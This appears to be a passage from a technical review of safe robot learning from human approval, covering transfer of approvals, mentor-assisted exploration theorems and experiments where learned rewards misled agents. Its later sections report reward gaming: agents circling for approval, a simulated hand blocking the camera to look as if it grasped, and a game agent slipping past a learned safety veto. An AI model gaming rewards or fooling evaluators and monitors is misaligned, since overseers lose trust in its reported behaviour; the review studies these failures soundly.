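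### How far an approval reaches

The assumption about similar risks can be expressed as a distance. Let *p* be the probability that an action is acceptable in the state where a person judged it, and suppose that this probability changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. At distance *d*, it is then at least *p* − *Ld*. If the robot requires a probability of at least *q*, it can rely on the approval only where

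$$p - Ld \ge q, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d \le \frac{p-q}{L}$$

The fraction on the right is the transfer radius. With the invented values *p* = 0.99, *L* = 0.2 per grid square and *q* = 0.95, the radius is 0.04 / 0.2, or 0.2 of a square. The approval does not transfer even to the next square, because the guaranteed probability there is only 0.79.

Collecting more approvals barely increases the radius, which cannot exceed a quarter of a square in this example because *p* cannot exceed 1. The 0.95 requirement is also lenient. If each push independently has a 0.95 probability of being acceptable, the chance that 14 pushes are all acceptable is below 50%.

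Approvals transfer less far on the real cup table than in the illustration. At the east edge, the acceptability of a push east drops from nearly 1 to 0 within one square, so *L* must be close to 1. Because *L* describes the steepest change anywhere on the table, the edge also shrinks the radius in the middle, where every push is harmless.

A better description of the state solves this problem. Suppose the robot describes each square by a single number, 5 if the table continues to the east and 0 if it ends there. The 40 squares where the table continues are at distance 0 from each other and at distance 5 from the eight edge squares. An *L* of 0.2 fits these distances, so one approval of a push east covers all 40 squares and none of the edge squares. As with the features for Similarity, the programmer has to know about the danger first to choose this description.

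### The Heaven or Hell problem

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. It can find out only by choosing, and a wrong choice is permanent.

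Most theories of reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from every error. Some assume that it is reset to a starting state at regular intervals, and others that it can reach any state from any other. Another way to avoid the problem of irreversible errors is to judge the agent only on what it does from its current state onwards. By that standard, an agent trapped in a terrible state performs perfectly if no action available to it would be better.

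Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a mentor and assume local generalization. Let μ(*s*,*a*) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* avoids a catastrophe, which is their word for an irreversible error, and let π<sup>m</sup>(*s*) be the action the mentor would take in *s*. For any two states *s* and *s'*, they assume that

$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

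The first term on the left is the safety of the action the mentor would take in the current state *s*. The second is the safety of taking, in *s*, the action the mentor would take in *s'*. The inequality limits how much safety the agent can lose by copying, in proportion to the distance between the states.

The transfer radius compares one action in two states, whereas local generalization compares two actions in one state. Copying an action is therefore safe where the mentor's answers agree, however far apart the states are. If a mentor pushes east wherever the table continues, the agent can copy that push between any of those 40 squares. Between (4,2) and (5,2), the inequality still requires an *L* of 1. With that value it holds on any grid, because probabilities differ by at most 1 and different squares are at least 1 apart, so it gives the agent no information about a neighbouring square.

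Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar cancer risks if their density and location are also similar. But if the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, local generalization may fail when the description treats size as an ordinary number. They answer that a more careful description would not count the two spots as similar.

They add that the agent needs neither this description nor the value of *L*, only a way to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measurement has to place 3 and 3.1 mm far apart, and somebody or something must still supply the knowledge that they differ.

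### Why local generalization is not enough

An agent that asked its mentor at every step would be as safe as the mentor but would never work alone. Researchers therefore want the number of questions to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the share of steps with a question falls towards zero.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that local generalization alone is not enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe while asking sublinearly many questions. For any such agent, there are worlds in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does if it runs long enough. This holds even if the agent knows *L* and every future state in advance.

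The proof uses worlds with two actions, where each state is a random number between 0 and 1. It divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. Because the two actions are equally safe at the boundaries, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer about one section therefore doesn't show which action is safe in any other.

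For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. At least 9,000 sections receive no question, so the agent has to guess there and will be wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but over the whole run the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

The mentor in this example follows a rule with 10,000 unrelated parts, which nobody could learn from a thousand answers. To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two answers. Rules of the form "push east up to a certain column, then stop" have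 a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule stops at one column and pushes at another farther east.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the states the agent meets are not too concentrated in any small region. If the states can arise in any way, a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, must be finite instead. Either way, the sixth assumption is that the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable rule.

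### An agent that asks in unfamiliar states

With this extra assumption, an agent can be both safe and increasingly independent. The 2025 algorithm combines a learned policy with a test for unfamiliar states:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for states in which the mentor named the same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If that distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor names and stores the answer.
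4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks the mentor at random on some steps and uses the answers to improve the learned policy. If a random question comes up in a familiar state, the agent takes the proposed action even if the mentor names a different one. The proof holds even if the agent doesn't follow the mentor's answer, but a real robot would have no reason to ignore it.

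Suppose the cup is on (5,2), the learned policy proposes a push east, and the nearest state in which the mentor named that push is (4,2), one square away. If ε is below 1, the agent asks the mentor, who names a push along the edge towards the goal. If ε is 1 or more, the agent pushes the cup off the table. Unlike Active AMPS, this algorithm can act without the mentor in new states that are close enough to old ones.

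The algorithm's learned policy limits how many mistakes the agent makes. Its distance test keeps the added risk from each mistake to at most *L*ε, because the mentor named the same action in a state no further away than ε. The agent's total risk therefore exceeds the mentor's by at most *L*ε times the number of mistakes. A smaller ε reduces the added risk per mistake but makes the agent ask more questions.

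### What the guarantee costs

For *T* steps in a space of *n* dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set ε to *T*<sup>−1/(*n*+1)</sup>. The number of questions then grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The exponent is always below 1, so the number is sublinear, but the exponent approaches 1 as *n* increases. The following figures are for a million steps and ignore all constants.

| Dimensions of the state | Threshold ε | Number of questions |
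|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 930,000 |

The agent has to ask more questions in higher dimensions because it needs an answer near every place it might visit. With points spaced 0.1 apart, it takes about 100 to fill a square with sides of length 1, but about ten billion to fill a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides. The algorithm keeps the number of questions below the number of steps by using a larger threshold in higher dimensions, which makes each mistake worse. If the state were an embedding of 100 numbers, like the one in Deep TAMER, the agent would ask on more than nine steps out of ten.

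The limit on the added risk is weak as well. It is proportional to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup> multiplied by the logarithm of *T*. For a million steps in two dimensions, the first factor is 0.1 and the second is about 14. If the other constants are all 1, the limit is therefore 1.4, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit falls below 1% only after about 10<sup>22</sup> steps. These are worst-case figures, and an actual agent might do far better.

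The 2024 version of the algorithm needed about 250,000 questions in two dimensions and dealt only with avoiding catastrophes, though its limit on the added risk shrank slightly faster. The 2025 paper's main result is that an agent that avoids catastrophes in this way also earns nearly as much reward per step as its mentor in the long run, even if it is never reset. In the proof, the mentor and the agent start in the same state and follow their own paths, so an agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven falls further behind at every step.

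This result also covers traps, assuming that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to almost the same next states as the mentor's own choice would. Under this assumption, the agent enters traps hardly more often than its mentor does, but if the mentor is careless, the agent will be about as careless.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar situation. An earlier paper, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), shows how an agent can fail at this. The experiment used CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. A second trained agent acted as the mentor.

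Every method of asking improved the agent's results. But when the agent asked because it was unsure of its next action, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when a program detected unusual images or internal states worked better, but no better than asking at random moments. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. In such a representation, a level with the coin in the wrong place can look just like a familiar one.

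### Naming an action and approving one

The theorems assume a mentor who names an action before the agent has tried anything. In policy shaping and TAMER, the teacher judges an action after the robot has taken it. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a mentor can tell the agent which action to take, but a teacher who only judges past actions has to wait for the agent to choose, and half the time the first disapproval comes when the agent is already in Hell.

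The difference becomes smaller if the teacher can refuse an action before it happens, as SPARC allows. A robot could propose actions in a fixed order and take the first one the teacher accepts. On the cup table, this takes at most five proposals, as long as at least one action is acceptable. If the teacher always judges the same proposal the same way, the accepted action depends only on the state, so this procedure could replace a mentor. The teacher would have to answer up to five times as often, and the resulting policy would still have to be simple enough to learn.

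Stored approvals could reduce the number of questions the agent has to ask. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent some data at the start so that its questions don't have to cover the whole space. A household's record of approved actions could provide such data, but only where the approved action is also the one the mentor would have named. A mentor may approve of several actions in the same state, while the algorithm is designed for one.

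### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel protect the agent from traps by requiring a way back. Most theories of exploration assume ergodicity, which means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. But a helicopter that has crashed can't return to the air by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow only plans under which the robot, if recalled at a random moment, could return to its home state with at least a chosen probability δ.

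Moldovan and Abbeel require the robot to have a single return plan, and they calculate that plan's chance of success over all the possibilities. They do this because a way back may exist that the robot can't identify. In one of their examples, the return route is equally likely to be either of two paths, and no single plan would work in both cases. Deciding whether a suitable exploration plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which makes the robot refuse some moves that would have been safe.

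The researchers tested the method on a simulated Mars rover exploring an area of 2 km by 1 km. With a required return probability of 98%, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 7,680 units, compared with 3,214 for an unrestricted rover, which soon got stuck in a crater. With a required probability of 70%, the rover reduced its uncertainty by 35,975 units. Requiring a guaranteed return made safe exploration impossible.

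The method needs a probability distribution over the ways the world might respond to each action. For the rover, satellite measurements of the terrain provided the starting point for this distribution. The method also protects only what the state includes. After a robot arm breaks a cup, it can usually still return to its starting position. The method therefore counts the break as a trap only if the state includes whether the cup is whole, because then the robot cannot get back to its home state.

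### Measuring safety with a margin

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine a way back with a transfer radius. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, measures some quantity related to safety, such as the steepness of the ground, which must stay above a threshold *h*. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, estimates this quantity for every state and gives a margin of error, which is smaller near states the robot has measured. From this the robot gets a cautious lower estimate *l*(*s'*) for each known state *s'*. It counts a new state *s* as safe if, for some known safe state,

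$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

This is the transfer radius rule, but with a measurement instead of a probability. The new state must also be one step from a known safe state and have a path back through safe states. Among the states it can visit, the robot chooses the one it is least certain about, provided a good reading there could enlarge the safe area.

A measurement can transfer further than an approval because it shows the size of the safety margin. Suppose the cup robot counts the squares between the cup and the east edge, and a push east requires at least one. This number changes by 1 per square, so *L* is 1. A reading of 3 on (2,2) then shows that the push is safe up to two squares away, which includes (4,2) and correctly excludes (5,2). With a required probability of 0.95, an approval never has a margin of more than 0.05. A teacher who could say how close an action came to being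 unacceptable would give the robot much more information.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The designer has to supply the outcome of every action, a set of safe starting states, the values of *L* and the safety threshold, and limits on how irregular the measured quantity is. In their simulation of Mars, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater. It soon got stuck when they removed the check for a way back, and it crossed the crater's edge when they removed the safety threshold.

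The proof does not cover that simulation, because the researchers replaced the formula for the margin of error with a fixed multiple of 2 and did not use *L* to decide which states were safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that such substitutions are usual in this family of methods. They know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt, which SafeMDP extends, that kept the margins the theory requires, and they found in experiments that a fixed multiple can fail even in fairly easy cases. The correct formula needs an upper limit on the RKHS norm, a measure of how irregular a function is, and engineers currently have no reliable way to work out that limit from what they know about a machine.

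Fiedler and colleagues propose a method whose safety depends only on *L* and a limit on measurement errors. *L* has a clearer meaning, and they suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind their article, found that the method was safe and outperformed existing ones on several types of function. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating *L* is about as difficult as estimating the norm, and proposes estimating the norm from data instead. Estimating *L* is harder still for an owner's approval, since no law of physics determines how quickly an acceptable action becomes unacceptable.

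### Pessimism about new events

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no measure of similarity. It assigns a probability to each of a list of possible world models and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. If the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets the mentor act.

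Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a cup falling off the table. Alongside the true model, the list contains a copy that is identical except that all reward stops forever once a cup falls. As long as no cup has fallen, the copy predicts everything as well as the true model, so experience cannot rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the copy, and so it either avoids the fall or leaves the decision to the mentor, even if nobody has told it that falls are bad or described one to it.

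The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's initial probability. If that initial probability was one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking a question falls to zero, but they give no figure for how long this takes.

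The list must contain the true model of the world and a model of the mentor. A list broad enough to make this likely is too large for any computer to handle, so practical methods can only approximate the agent. The theorem also applies to harmful and harmless events alike, so a robot pessimistic enough never to be the first to break a cup may also wait for its mentor to open a new cupboard first.

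### When the mentor is away

Both the pessimistic agent and the one that asks in unfamiliar states need a mentor who can answer at once. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has nobody to ask. In each state, it either follows an existing policy or abstains from acting. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and that changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between states.

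The agent knows one thoroughly familiar state where the policy works well, and measures unfamiliarity by distance from it. It always abstains beyond a trusted radius of log *T*. Inside the radius, it divides the space into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until it learns from the results that the policy is harmful there. It can make mistakes inside the radius, but the limit on how quickly results change limits how bad those mistakes can be.

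Liaw and Plaut prove that this agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, falls to zero if the states always come from the same distribution. They also prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on the first step, however unfamiliar the state, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every state is far from the familiar one, no agent can learn where acting would be worthwhile, so it does best to abstain every time. The total loss also still grows faster in higher dimensions, with its main part growing roughly as *T*<sup>(*n*+1)/(*n*+2)</sup> over *T* steps in *n* dimensions.

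When a robot is alone with a cup on an unfamiliar square, abstaining means leaving the cup where it is. Of the five actions on the cup table, ending the attempt comes closest to this. Other tasks have no such action. For example, a robot holding a pan over a lit stove can't make the situation safe by doing nothing.

| Method | What somebody must supply in advance | What the agent does in an unfamiliar state |
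|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | A learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a reliable measure of distance | Asks the mentor |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Probabilities for how the world might respond, and a home state | Enters only if it can probably return |
| SafeMDP | The outcome of every action, safe starting states, a safety threshold, *L* and limits on irregularity | Enters only if nearby measurements show that it is safe and has a way back |
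| Cohen and Hutter | Lists of models that include the true world and the mentor | Assumes the worst, and lets the mentor act if no plan looks worthwhile |
| Liaw and Plaut | A state where the policy works, *L*, the size of measurement errors and a safe way to do nothing | Abstains |

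## Experiments in which learned approval led the agent wrong

Several experiments show what an agent does when one of these assumptions fails. One of the seven failures below occurred on a physical robot, and the other six occurred in simulations or video games.

| What the agent did | Setting | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped a correct behaviour after a person praised it | Physical wheeled robot | One researcher |
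| Circled instead of reaching the goal | Simulated car | 19 people |
| Walked back and forth on a path without entering the house | Virtual dogs and children | 540 people |
| Spun its arm, or moved a spoon behind a patient's head | Simulated robots | A program |
| Kept the ball in play without trying to score | Pong, a video game | A program |
| Held its hand in front of an object instead of grasping it | Simulated robot hand | People |
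| Earned points by dying in a way that a learned safety check missed | Road Runner, a video game | Two researchers |

The wrong-drawer and wrong-object failures of general reward models add two cases on real robot arms.

### Approval that depends on the learner's skill

People's approval of the same action in the same state can change. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and showed it performing at that level for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, avoiding the forbidden squares but going farther than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

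The average judgement of the first step of that route was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The last two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed significantly from the first. These results contradict the assumption that an approval stays valid as the robot's skill changes.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is useful if the learner interprets it correctly. They model it with the advantage function:

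$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here *Q* is the total future reward if the learner takes action *a* and then follows its current policy π, and *V* is the total if it follows π from the start. The advantage is therefore how much taking *a* improves on the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose the cup is on (5,2), one push from the goal, and the robot acts well on every other square. Pushing the cup west is worth about 79 points, because the robot can still reach the goal in two more pushes. If the robot usually pushes the cup off the table, which loses 125 points, pushing west has an advantage of 204. Once the robot has learned to push the cup straight to the goal for 100 points, the advantage of pushing west falls to −21, so a sensible teacher would approve of that push at first and disapprove of it later.

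The researchers' remedy is an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It changes the policy's weights θ after each judgement *f* by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The fraction is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Even weak approval therefore strengthens the action, and a lack of feedback leaves the weights unchanged. TAMER instead trains its prediction to match the human's judgement, so weak approval can lower a high prediction.

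MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this flaw on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times quickly, then taught it to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward.

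For example, suppose the robot predicts an approval of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The single press counts as +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, TAMER moves the prediction for staying halfway towards 1, to 2.5, so moving forward becomes the preferred action. COACH would raise the robot's preference for staying by 0.5.

The robot learned all five behaviours in the study with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three simple ones, such as following the ball, but failed to learn the two that the trainer taught in parts. One of these was to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. After the trainer taught the robot to go to the cylinder, it had lost some of what it had learned about going to the ball and drifted off course.

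The other was to drive to the cylinder, which the trainer taught by using the ball as a lure and then giving a reward of +4. COACH applied this reward to a long history of actions. With the researchers' settings, the reward's effect halves about every four minutes going back in time, compared with every half second for an ordinary reward. TAMER has no such mechanism, so its failure here is weak evidence about how it interprets approval.

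This is the only failure in the table from a physical robot, and the evidence for it is weak. The only trainer was one of the researchers, and they measured no success rates. The researchers designed the ball-and-cylinder case to expose the flaw, though they report that TAMER failed in it consistently.

COACH's convergence proof requires feedback that follows the advantage function or a similar quantity. The advantage depends on the robot's policy, which a teacher can only estimate by watching the robot. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including the advantage feedback for which it was designed. It also proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

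Robotics researchers still rarely check what feedback means. Of the 20 robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only two measured whether the feedback was correct, and one measured its timing. They also note that people respond to the robot while it adapts to them, so the conditions for learning keep changing.

### Circling to collect approval

A robot that seeks the most total approval can collect more by pushing a cup back and forth forever than by finishing the task. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. It arises partly because people praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier studies, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total.

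To find out how often circuits spoil learning, Knox and Stone took 19 people's approval models from the Mountain Car task and used each one, unchanged, as the reward function for a new agent. Each agent learned over 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. They repeated this with discount factors from 0, where only the next approval counts, to 1, where all future approvals count equally.

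With a discount factor of 1, the agent ended with the worst possible performance under all 19 models, and with 0.99 it did so under 18 of them. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. It usually performed well at first, then suddenly got worse as it discovered that staying in the valley earned more predicted approval. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five were going round in circuits.

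Discounting by 1% per step does little to stop an agent from repeating a circuit instead of going to the goal. A circuit that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, and a trainer may be unable to offer that much for reaching the goal.

The remedy is to give future approvals little or no weight, as TAMER does. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier researchers had all discounted human reward unusually heavily, often with factors between 0.7 and 0.9, though none had remarked on the pattern. The drawback is that the agent learns which actions people like but not the goal those actions serve. If something blocks the usual route, the agent lacks the knowledge of the goal that would let it plan another.

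The 19 people had trained agents that ignored future approval, which weakens the experiment because they might have judged differently if their agents had started to circle. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in a grid world, in which people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test. They conclude from both experiments that tasks with a goal require heavy discounting. They later found, in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), that people's general positivity can also cause problems in tasks without an end point, if the agent updates its estimates mostly for nearby states.

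### Praise as communication

Trainers could prevent circuits by rewarding only the final step or by punishing backward steps more severely. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether people do this. Participants taught a virtual dog on a nine-square grid to walk two squares up a path and two squares right into a house, without entering a garden.

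In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate steps, each by a different dog. They also said which combinations of punishment and reward a dog would accept. Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one circuit that their own answers implied was worthwhile for the dog, even though people rewarded and punished about equally overall. A loop up the path, down through the garden and back to the start earned an average of +1.20, where one treat is worth +1, because people praised the dog for leaving the garden as well as for following the path.

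In another experiment, people kept praising a dog that no longer needed it. The dog was pre-programmed and walked the route perfectly for seven game days in a row. Praise for the intermediate steps declined but never reached zero.

People then trained real learning algorithms over ten game days, in three experiments with 180 participants each. Four of the six algorithms tried to maximize total reward. The other two treated each reward or punishment as a sign that the step was right or wrong, and inferred the intended route. Participants taught these two the whole task. The reward-maximizing learners generally learned to stay on the path, but often walked back and forth on it instead of entering the house. The result was similar when the learner looked like a child instead of a dog, and when it never explored at random.

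Participants did not reduce their praise when a learner exploited it. In the first of the three experiments, they even praised intermediate steps more when teaching learners that could plan ahead, which were better at exploiting that praise. A simulated teacher that gave rewards only at the goal taught all six algorithms, so the task was not too hard to learn.

Breaking a circuit takes fairly strong punishment. On the cup table, with each approval worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for each push away from the goal would have to be greater than 0.71. With a smaller penalty, a robot one push from the goal would earn more by backing off, returning and then finishing than by finishing immediately.

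Ho and colleagues give good evidence for treating approval as a statement about an action, as policy shaping does, rather than as a reward to collect. But not everyone gives approval this way. In their first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. A robot that counts approvals would record those backward steps as correct.

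### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

A learner can interpret approval correctly and still be wrong about what earned it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated robot tasks where they knew the true reward. In one, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. In the others, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm.

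The researchers recorded runs by a skilled policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. A program compared every pair of runs using the true reward, and a neural network learned to predict the results. A new policy then trained for a million steps to maximize the network's scores. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons (largest set) | Success with 780 comparisons | With 7,140 | With 52,326 | Success when trained on the true reward |
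|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More data substantially improved results only in the feeding task. The largest set contained every pairing of just 324 runs, so most of the extra comparisons showed the same kinds of behaviour. The network scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the poor results were not due to a failure to maximize the learned reward. In the feeding task, it gave the failing policy an average score of 277 and the policy trained on the true reward an average of 124.

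In most recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Both rules reward moving the spoon from 10 centimetres in front of the mouth to 2 centimetres. Once the spoon passes the mouth, only the learned rule rewards further movement, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. This violates the assumption that similar states carry similar risks, since the same movement changes from helpful to harmful at the mouth.

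In the reaching task, the network relied on features that did not affect the true reward. That reward depended only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the network also received the joints' angles and speeds and the target's position. In the recorded runs, higher speed correlated slightly with higher reward. The network gave speed a small positive weight, and the robot folded its arm and spun it much faster than in the recordings. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features that Tien and colleagues removed. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the network there had misused a relevant feature.

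A missing feature can be just as harmful. In one version of the feeding experiment, a network that received information about the food produced a policy that succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without that information, the success rate fell to 4.0%, and the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. The information was necessary for learning what people wanted but not for carrying out the task, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

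Occasional wrong answers in the comparisons also led to a far worse policy. The simulated teacher erred in less than 3% of cases, and the network's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers. Across these experiments, accuracy predicted behaviour poorly, and one network with 99.5% accuracy led to worse results than another with 98.5%.

In a simulated running task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the network learned roughly the right reward from the two larger datasets. The scratching task was much harder because its reward combined contact, movement and limited force. More data, a larger network and perfect answers were not enough. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

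A program made all the comparisons, so the study does not show how often human teachers would cause such failures. People could cause more of them by making mistakes, or fewer by choosing more informative examples.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to CoinRun, where agents learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Masked IRL (2025) addresses one cause by having a language model mark which features matter for an instruction. This should help with irrelevant joint speeds, but not with a relevant distance that the reward model uses incorrectly.

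### How optimization makes rare errors common

A reward model can predict most human comparisons correctly and still lead a robot wrong, because selecting for high scores also selects for rare errors that inflate them. Suppose one run in a thousand exploits an error in the reward model and scores higher than any run that doesn't. Only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs include such a run, so the model can still predict 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But a robot that keeps the highest-scoring of its attempts will choose an exploiting run 9.5% of the time with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it repeatedly makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

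Tien and colleagues measured this shift in the feeding task with EPIC, a measure of distance between two reward functions. On the recorded runs, the reward learned from slightly unreliable answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers (0.136 vs 0.165). But in the states the robot visited while maximizing the learned reward, the reward learned from unreliable answers was further from the true reward (0.164 vs 0.130), so a test on recorded data would have given the worse reward function the better score.

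Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent using only comparisons collected at the start of training and judged by a program. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same movements. The researchers attribute this to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward, because the agent later visited different states from those in the early clips. An untrained agent rarely scores, so those clips probably contained far more lost points than won ones.

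The proposed remedy of collecting new comparisons throughout training does not always work. Tien and colleagues tried it over 50 rounds, adding ten runs from the newest policy and retraining the network each time. The network's accuracy stayed high, but the policy still performed poorly. They call this test preliminary.

To keep the robot near familiar states, a second network was trained to distinguish recorded behaviour from new behaviour, and the robot lost points for moving away from the recordings. This penalty depended on the second network's accuracy. Performance got even worse, apparently because the robot could now exploit errors in both networks.

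Sometimes the reward model predicts approval correctly but the person is wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of Christiano and colleagues' work, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but blocked the camera's view so that it only appeared to grasp it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the evaluators saw the scene from a single angle and could not tell the difference. Their mistake violates the assumption that the teacher's original judgement is correct.

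More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image, which helped evaluators estimate depth. The announcement gives no figures for how often the hand did this before or after the change. Poor camera views still cause errors in the general reward models of 2026, despite their larger datasets.

### A learned veto in three video games

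A designer might try to contain all these errors with a separate safety check that rejects dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained such a check from human decisions. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched an agent play a slowed-down video game and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent lost points for the attempt.

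A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set its threshold low enough that it should miss no catastrophe, even if it sometimes blocked harmless actions. They defined a different catastrophe for each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
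| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker did not noticeably slow learning. In Pong, it also worked for other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A learned veto can therefore transfer to new agents if the dangerous states are easy to recognize.

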